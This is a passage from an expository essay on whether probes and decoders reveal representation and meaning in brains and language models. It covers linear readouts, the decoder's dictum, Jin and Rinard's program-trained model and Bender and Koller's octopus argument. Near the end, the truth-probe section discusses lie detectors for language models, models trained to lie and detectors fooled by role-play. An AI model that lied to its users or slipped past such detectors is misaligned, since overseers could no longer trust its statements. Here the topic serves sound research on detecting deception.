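Researchers can also subtract what static vectors predict from a model's activity. When Barenholtz did this, the R² for predicting coordinates from Llama's activity fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, while removing the same amount of variance along random directions made almost no difference. Any two sets of vectors that both encode a place's country will overlap like this, even if they come from different sources, so the subtraction shows what the model and the static vectors share but not how the model acquired it.

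### Do transformers read their own activity linearly?

Ivanova and colleagues doubt that linear readouts suit language models, because most transformations between layers are nonlinear. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture makes features linearly readable. Who is right depends partly on which step of a layer one considers.

An attention head copies information between tokens. At position i, it gives each token j up to that point a weight a_ij and adds

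Σⱼ a_ij W_O W_V xⱼ

to the stream, where xⱼ is the vector at token j, and W_V and W_O are fixed matrices. For given weights, this is linear in xⱼ. The output matrix W_U is linear too. It turns the final vector h into one score per token, W_U h, so the score for "piano" is a weighted sum of the components of h.

Other steps aren't linear. An attention head calculates its weights a_ij by taking products of the vectors at two positions and then applying an exponential function. Each layer also has an MLP block, which could distinguish vertical from horizontal stripes in the four-pixel pictures where every linear readout fails.

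Saurez and colleagues prove a theorem about features that a linear step can read. Suppose some fixed combination φ of the token scores gives the value g of a feature f in every context c:

φᵀW_U h(c) = g(f(c)).

Setting w = W_Uᵀφ gives wᵀh(c) = g(f(c)), so a single direction w works in every context. The proof is short because the theorem assumes the feature is linearly readable, which is what a probe is supposed to test. The theorem doesn't show that any particular property, such as being an instrument, meets this assumption. Saurez and colleagues also say that the way heads compute their weights may not follow the same rule.

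Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the output matrix. The network got about 95% of answers right, but a linear probe on the MLP's input got only about 20%, where guessing would get about 1%. With some other random starting weights, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. Saurez and colleagues take this as evidence that linear readability depends on a linear output step. But it also shows that a network can use information that a linear probe mostly misses, and ordinary transformers have an MLP block in every layer. A linear probe is therefore easiest to justify near the output, and its failure in a middle layer is weak evidence that the next block can't use the information.

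Most transformers also normalise the stream before each block uses it, in the simplest version by dividing the vector by its length and multiplying by a constant. Suppose the "instrument" component is 3 and everything else in the vector has length 4. The total length is 5, so, ignoring the constant, the next block receives 3/5 = 0.6. If everything else has length 40, the block receives only about 0.07, although a probe on the raw stream still reads 3.

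Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, show that the common scaling factor in normalisation makes separate parts of the activity interfere when an attention head computes its weights. The model can avoid this interference only by learning to keep the parts at right angles to each other and each part at a constant length. Saurez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their assumptions, although GPT-2 and Llama both normalise the stream before the output matrix is applied. Dividing all token scores by the same number doesn't change their order, so the linear account still holds for which token ranks first, but not for how strongly the model favours it.

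Researchers can at least apply the model's own normalisation before training a probe. He et al. suggest going further and building a probe that resembles the real circuit between two components. This is possible because researchers know a network's weights but not a brain's.

A direction that works well on short prompts may not represent the same thing later in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information can be represented as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. This mainly affected information related to the conversation, while the representation of generic facts generally changed little. The direction may track something like "true in this conversation", which tests on isolated sentences couldn't distinguish from "true". Researchers should test a probe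 at several points in a conversation, much as neuroscientists test a decoder on a new session.

A linear probe's success also leaves open how the activity is organised. Since a plain sum of word vectors has no word order, Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks combine each word vector f with a vector r for its role, such as subject or object, and add up the products:

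Σᵢ fᵢrᵢᵀ.

Suppose a sentence is represented as a sum of outer products, each combining a word's vector with a vector r for its role. Multiplying this sum by a vector u with r·u = 1 for the subject role and 0 for the others leaves only the subject's word vector. This operation is linear, so a linear probe can do it. Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to the activity of three language models, including Qwen3-8B, at the full stop of each sentence, where the token's own embedding reveals nothing about the subject. The structure explained more than 60% of the variance. But all their sentences followed the template of "the actor will see the chef", so the subject was always the second word. Testing passive sentences such as "the chef was seen by the actor" would show whether the roles are grammatical or only positions in the sentence.

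## What a successful probe shows about meaning

Knowing who saw whom is only part of knowing what a sentence means. "Meaning" has several senses, and a readout can recover meaning in one sense but not in another.

### Three senses of "meaning"

Two words can be similar in meaning because people use them in similar textual contexts, as with "piano" and "violin". Meaning can also consist of reference and truth conditions, which connect language to the world. "Piano" refers to pianos, and "The piano is out of tune" is true only if a certain piano is out of tune. People also use "meaning" for the role a sentence plays in guiding inference or action. Someone who hears that the piano is out of tune may conclude that the recital will go badly, or phone a tuner.

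Embeddings come from the contexts in which words occur, so an embedding target tests similarity of use and is a poor test of truth conditions. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar embeddings, although nothing can be both at once. The averaged content-word vectors that Pereira and colleagues used as sentence targets would be the same for "The piano is in tune" and "The piano is not in tune". Embeddings do contain some information about the world, since Barenholtz could predict the latitude of places from GloVe vectors, but a decoder can score well on an embedding target without recovering that information. No embedding target can test a sentence's role in inference or action, because that requires evidence about what the person or model does with the sentence.

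Targets made of labels, such as "names an instrument", come closer to reference. However, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that ordinary probing recovers concepts such as "cat", not propositions such as "the cat sat on the mat", and only propositions can be true or false. The paper describes a method by Feng and colleagues that partly overcomes this by recovering lists of propositions that hold in a small described world, for example that Greg lives in Italy. It also notes that probing works for states like belief but doesn't obviously extend to goals. Researchers can label which propositions are true, but they usually have no independent information about a system's goals.

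### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues reject the inference from decoding to representation even for a modest notion of representation. By their definition, a representation is an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of the information it carries. They reconstruct the argument for the decoder's dictum roughly as follows:

1. If a decoder can distinguish experimental conditions from brain activity, the activity contains information about those conditions.
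2. If a group of neurons represents something, some procedure can decode it, since otherwise the rest of the brain couldn't decode it either.
3. A state represents what it carries information about, provided that the information is in a format the system can use.
4. Linear classifiers are similar enough to the brain's own way of reading activity that anything they can decode is in such a format.
5. Successful decoding is therefore good evidence of representation.

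Premise 2 gives the conclusion little support, because it goes from representation to decoding and the conclusion goes from decoding to representation. Ritchie and colleagues accept the first two premises and are willing to grant something like the third, but they object to premise 4.

A linear classifier can use different information than the brain does. Ritchie and colleagues' main example is orientation in V1. If the classifier picks up responses to the edges of the stimulus, its success isn't a good reason to believe that V1 represents orientation, even though V1 does. They also cite a simulation by Davis and colleagues in which a classifier reliably decoded a signal that wasn't a pattern across voxels, although a conventional analysis of average activity missed it. Successful decoding therefore doesn't guarantee that the information was in the pattern.

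Ritchie and colleagues consider several replies to their criticism of the dictum. They answer the claim that no careful scientist believes it by quoting six papers that state or strongly imply it, including reviews by researchers who helped to develop the method. Another reply limits the dictum to the regions where decoding works best, but for motion this would favour V1 over V5/MT+, the area specialised for motion.

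A better reply is that decoded information often predicts behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues agree that this is valuable evidence, but they don't think it is enough. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether a person perceives a visual illusion, but V1 may contribute by influencing later areas without representing the illusion itself. More generally, a region may carry information that correlates with what the brain uses but is in a format that later areas can't read.

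They propose testing whether the structure of the activity predicts behaviour through a psychological model. Suppose a classifier draws a boundary between patterns for animals and patterns for objects, with "dog" far from the boundary and "starfish" close to it. Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, treats distance from such a boundary as strength of evidence, so people should take longer to classify the starfish. Carlson and Ritchie found in fMRI and MEG studies that people responded faster to objects whose patterns were farther from the boundary. In a similar study, Sha and colleagues compared brain activity with people's judgements of how similar various animals and objects are. The best match was a graded scale of animacy, not a sharp division between living and non-living things.

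These tests are stricter than decoding because they predict differences among items that the classifier labels correctly. Ritchie and colleagues argue that information can hardly be in an unusable format if that format predicts behaviour, but this seems too strong. An area that receives a copy of the activity driving the decision will have the same distances between items and predict reaction times equally well, even if nothing uses the copy. Ritchie and colleagues themselves say that the existing results aren't enough to support conclusions about representation.

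### The case for decoding

Kriegeskorte and Douglas take a more cautious view than the dictum. They write that later neurons "might" use the information a decoder finds, and that decoding gives some evidence for and against theories of what a region does. They also want researchers to compare many models, because success with one model constrains theories only weakly.

On this view, the most informative results are contrasts, as when a linear decoder can tell cats from dogs it wasn't trained on using activity from a later visual area, but not using activity from the retina. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also propose ways to find out which features the decoder relies on. Researchers could train it on responses to natural photographs and test it on responses to artificial images that keep only the ears or only the eyes, or train it on activity from seeing objects and test it on activity from imagining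 them. Ritchie and colleagues' complaint that nobody knows what the classifier uses has less force against a decoder that passes several such tests.

Part of the dispute is about words. Ritchie and colleagues quote a 2013 paper in which Kriegeskorte and Kievit call a property "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of neural activity can read it out. Under that definition, linear decoding establishes explicit representation, apart from questions about measurement, but it doesn't show that the brain uses the information. There is a similar ambiguity in machine learning. Belinkov notes that researchers have variously taken a good probing score to show that the activity is a good representation of the property, that the information is readable, or that it is extractable.

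Even the new tests leave some choice about what the activity represents. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, imagine a neuroscientist who decodes "living" and "non-living" from brain activity and then dies, leaving only the pictures and the recordings. A colleague notices that the pictures show either small things or large things, and decodes "small" and "large" from the same recordings. Because every living thing in the pictures happened to be small and every non-living thing large, the data give no reason to prefer one label over the other.

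Gessell and colleagues compare this to an argument by the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past can't be sure that it means "rabbit", because "undetached rabbit parts" would fit every observation too. A third neuroscientist could test large animals and small objects, but some other category might fit those data equally well. As a real example, Gessell and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which Haxby and colleagues decoded categories such as bottles and shoes from the ventral part of the occipitotemporal cortex. Later studies found that activity there also varies with an object's real-world size and with whether it is animate.

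The argument shows that decoding can't prove what a pattern represents, but any scientific theory has untested rivals. If a decoder for "living" works for whales, ants, trucks and thimbles, we can rule out size, a plausible alternative. The remaining doubt matters only if someone can name another property that fits the data and that the brain might plausibly encode.

### Mechanisms that use the representation

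Many philosophers think that what a state means depends on what the system does with it. Citing the philosophers David Papineau and Fred Dretske, Gauthier and Ivanova argue in *Does the brain represent words?* that calling a brain pattern a "semantic representation" is incomplete without an account of the mechanisms that produce and use it. Embeddings reflect grammar, frequency and category as well as meaning, so a successful decoder could equally well be described as having found "elements of syntax". To choose between these descriptions, researchers would need to know which later process uses the activity and for what.

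A thermostat illustrates why use matters. The length of a metal strip in a drawer varies with the temperature, so the strip carries information about it. In a thermostat, the same strip switches the heating on and off. If it gets stuck and the heating comes on in a warm room, it makes sense to call the strip's position wrong. Nothing uses the strip in the drawer, so its length can't be wrong in this way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that information alone can't account for such misrepresentation, because on Dretske's definition a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so.

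Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into three criteria for representation that researchers can test on a language model. The criteria are that the model's activity carries information about a property, that the model uses this information to perform its task, and that the activity can misrepresent the property. Harding intends the criteria as building blocks for different theories, not as a strict definition.

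The information criterion only requires a probe that succeeds on new data. For use, researchers have to change the activity from h to h′ in a way that makes the property harder to read. Harding measures this by the entropy H of a probe's predictions. For every successful probe g that could plausibly resemble the way later layers read the property, the change must satisfy

H(g(h′)) > H(g(h)),

while probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If the change removes the information that the subject is singular, the two should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the output has changed but the model still treats the subject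 as singular.

The misrepresentation criterion tests whether correcting a representation also corrects the model's mistake. Harding imagines a version of BERT that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". BERT may represent "waltzes" as a verb, but a probe that labels it a verb doesn't confirm this, because the probe itself could be wrong. Researchers should edit BERT's activity until plausible probes label the word a noun, then check whether BERT accepts the sentence. If it does, the original activity misrepresented the word.

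Harding describes these criteria as ideals that real experiments can only approximate. Nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property, and the same components of a vector may carry several correlated properties. The criteria also depend on the task: activity might represent part of speech when a model judges grammar but not when it answers questions about geography. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying the criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general and therefore less useful as explanations. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. The objection may be right about definitions, but the test with "waltzes" is still valuable because it predicts that a specific edit will repair a specific mistake, and editing a merely correlated signal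 is unlikely to do that.

### A language model trained on programs

The meaning of a computer program is easier to define than that of a sentence. One can define it as the sequence of states the program produces from each starting point. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses this definition to test whether a language model learns meaning from text.

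Jin and Rinard's programs control a robot on an 8 × 8 grid. The five operations are move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations. Before each program, the training text gave five pairs of grids, written as symbols, that showed the world before and after the program ran, but never the states in between. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict the next token of this text. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grid pairs.

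The probes tested whether the model kept track of the intermediate states. Jin and Rinard averaged the model's activity over all layers after each operation it wrote, then trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The overall score was the geometric mean of the three accuracies. A linear probe scored 63.2%, a one-layer MLP 79.1%, and a two-layer MLP 82.3%.

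These scores have an obvious rival explanation. The activity might contain only the starting grid and a list of the operations so far, and the probe could have learned from its labels what each operation does. Hewitt and Liang's control task can't test this, because giving each state a random label destroys the step-by-step structure that such a probe would exploit. Jin and Rinard instead kept the programs and the activity but changed what the operations mean. In the "flip" version, left and right change places. In the "adversarial" version, all five operations get new meanings: "turn right" moves the robot forward, for example, and "move" turns it left. The table follows a robot that starts out facing north, with no obstacles near it:

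| Rules | After "turn right" | After "move" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Facing east, at the start | Facing east, one space east |
| Flip | Facing west, at the start | Facing west, one space west |
| Adversarial | Facing north, one space north | Facing west, one space north |

They then trained new probes to predict the new states from the old activity. If the activity is only a list of operations, a probe should learn any of the three sets of rules about equally well. If the model has worked out the original states, a probe for the new ones has to undo that work, and its score should fall. These are the scores for the current state, in per cent:

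| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Probes scored highest with the original rules in every row, and lowest with the adversarial rules, as Jin and Rinard predicted. The control also worked on a case where they knew the probe was doing the learning. Early in training, the model kept writing the same few programs, at one point producing nine "pick up" operations whatever the grids showed. Probes scored well because there was so little to learn, but they scored equally well with the flipped rules. They did better with the original rules only later in training.

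Jin and Rinard conclude that the probes did not learn all of the semantics themselves. Their result supports this, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed. The two-layer MLP lost only 1.7 points with the flipped rules, which could mean that it did most of the computation itself in both cases, or that it read the original state and mirrored it, which takes little computation.

The prompt may also have given the original rules an advantage, because it contained the final grids, which follow those rules. If the activity merely encoded where the robot should end up, this would help a probe for the original states more than one for the altered states, especially near the end of a program. Running the same comparison on an untrained model would show how much this matters, because the untrained model's activity also contains traces of the prompt but no learned rules.

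By Harding's criteria, the experiment provides evidence of information but not yet of use. In the second half of training, the linear probe's score closely tracked the share of correct programs (R² = 0.90). But this result comes from only about ten snapshots of one model, and any two quantities that improve during training will correlate. A direct test of use would change the model's activity so that the probes' output switches from "facing north" to "facing east", then check whether the model writes the operations that a robot facing east would need. The programs that the model gets wrong could be used to test for misrepresentation.

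Jin and Rinard also report that the activity predicts states the program has not yet reached. Two operations ahead, the two-layer MLP scored 77.3%, against 75.6% for repeating the true current state. One operation ahead, it scored 79.2%, below the 83.9% for repetition. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, because it can recover even the current state only imperfectly from the activity. Still, a lead of 1.7 points at one distance is weak evidence that the model plans ahead, and the final grids in the prompt could explain that lead.

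### Truth probes

A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true from a language model's activity as it processes the statement. A probe that could reveal what a model takes to be true might also reveal when the model's output is a lie. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's method on Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained the method's probes, which are MLPs with three hidden layers, on thousands of labelled statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, then tested them on a topic left out of training.

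The probes did well on ordinary statements about new topics. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negations. If a state is a belief that the earth orbits the sun, it should go with disbelief that the earth doesn't orbit the sun. These are the accuracies for layer 56 of 60, in per cent, where guessing gives about 50:

| Topic | Original statements | Negations | Negations, after training on the original statements and on negations from the other topic |
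|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Companies | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |

Scores below 50% mean that the probes tended to give a negated statement the same answer as the original. A probe that ignored "not" altogether would get a negation right exactly when it got the original wrong, so it would score about 18% on scientific facts and 23% on companies. The real probes were somewhere between ignoring negation and handling it correctly. They may have relied partly on how well the words in a statement go together, and "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together with or without "not".

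In the last column, the training data included the original version of every test statement and hundreds of negations from the other topic, yet the probes still did only slightly better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than the model's representation of truth. This is good evidence against those probes, but weaker evidence that LLaMA does not represent truth, because a few hundred negations on one topic may be too few to teach a large MLP how negation works in general. Levinstein and Herrmann also report that an unsupervised method by Burns and colleagues fails to generalise in basic ways.

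The labels are also a problem, because they record what is true, whereas a lie detector has to pick up what the model treats as true. If a model is wrong about 10% of the statements, a probe that tracked its beliefs perfectly would score 90%, and a probe that scored 100% would have to be using something else. Under Harding's criteria, if activity can misrepresent the truth, a probe for it should sometimes disagree with the labels, and the model's behaviour should then follow the probe. Researchers who choose probes by accuracy alone favour those that agree with the labels even where the model is wrong.

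Recent work has addressed some of these problems without solving them. A probe with only two labels must label every statement true or false, even one about a person absent from the model's training data. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions behind existing methods and proposes a probe with more than two classes. The probe uses conformal prediction, which attaches calibrated uncertainty to each answer. The extra classes let a probe separate "false" from "unknown", but they don't show that the model uses the distinction.

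A truth probe also needs to beat a model's own answers before its score is evidence that it detects something the model doesn't reveal. Anthropic asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not, including lies it had trained them to tell. On average, this method rated a random lie as more likely to be untruthful than a random truthful statement 82% of the time. The best method, which put the question to a model trained to be more honest, raised the figure to 88%. Anthropic also tried more complicated methods, including truth probing, and found it hard to make clear progress.

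Role-play makes the labels even harder to define. An actor who says "I am the king of Denmark" isn't lying, and neither is a model that plays a character on request. If the training examples of lies come from prompts that tell the model to deceive, a probe may learn to detect that the model is playing a part. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) deals with failures in role-play and with detectors that rely on spurious correlations. The directions described above that changed during a conversation raise a similar problem.

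### Whether form alone can give meaning

Some researchers think that no probe could find meaning in a model trained only on text, because such a model contains none. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. On this definition, a system with access only to forms has nothing to relate them to.

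They illustrate this with a very clever octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. It can keep up small talk. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to build a weapon out of sticks, the octopus fails, because it has never seen a bear or a stick and can't connect the words to them.

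Jin and Rinard present their results as evidence against this position, at least for programs. Bender and Koller had allowed that a system could learn meaning from programs accompanied by tests of what they do, but only if its developers equipped it with the "ability to identify and interpret unit tests". Jin and Rinard's model was given no such ability and was trained only to predict the next token. But the grids in its training text were themselves strings of symbols, and the probes tested whether the model could relate one set of symbols to another. The result is therefore evidence about whether text can teach rules for how states change, and hardly any evidence about whether words can refer to things such as bears. Jin and Rinard also cite a proof by Merrill and colleagues that, even for some programs, no system could learn the semantics from text, though the proof relies on strong assumptions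 that Jin and Rinard's experiment doesn't meet.

Other replies, which Harding summarises, question whether meaning has to come from contact with things. Piantadosi and Hill, and separately Pavlick, suggest that the content of a state depends on its role among the system's other states. "Piano" would get its meaning from the inferences connecting it with keys, music and heavy lifting, all of which a model could learn from text. This fits the third sense of meaning well but leaves reference unexplained, so Pavlick adds a causal theory of how words connect to things. Mollo and Millière argue that reference requires a task that involves the world, and that the later stages of training encourage models to perform such tasks. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model's words can refer because the model belongs, in the relevant sense, to a community of speakers whose words refer.

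Probes can help answer the question about roles. If changing "piano" to "flute" in a model's activity also changes its answers about weight, volume and the need for movers, the activity plays part of the role that the word plays for people. Probes alone cannot settle the question about reference. If one language model were trained on descriptions of a real group of islands and another on descriptions of a novelist's invented islands with exactly the same layout, a probe could recover the coordinates equally well from both, and interventions could change their answers about distances in the same way. Only the first model would have learned from text about real places, and no measurement of the activity alone would show which model that was.
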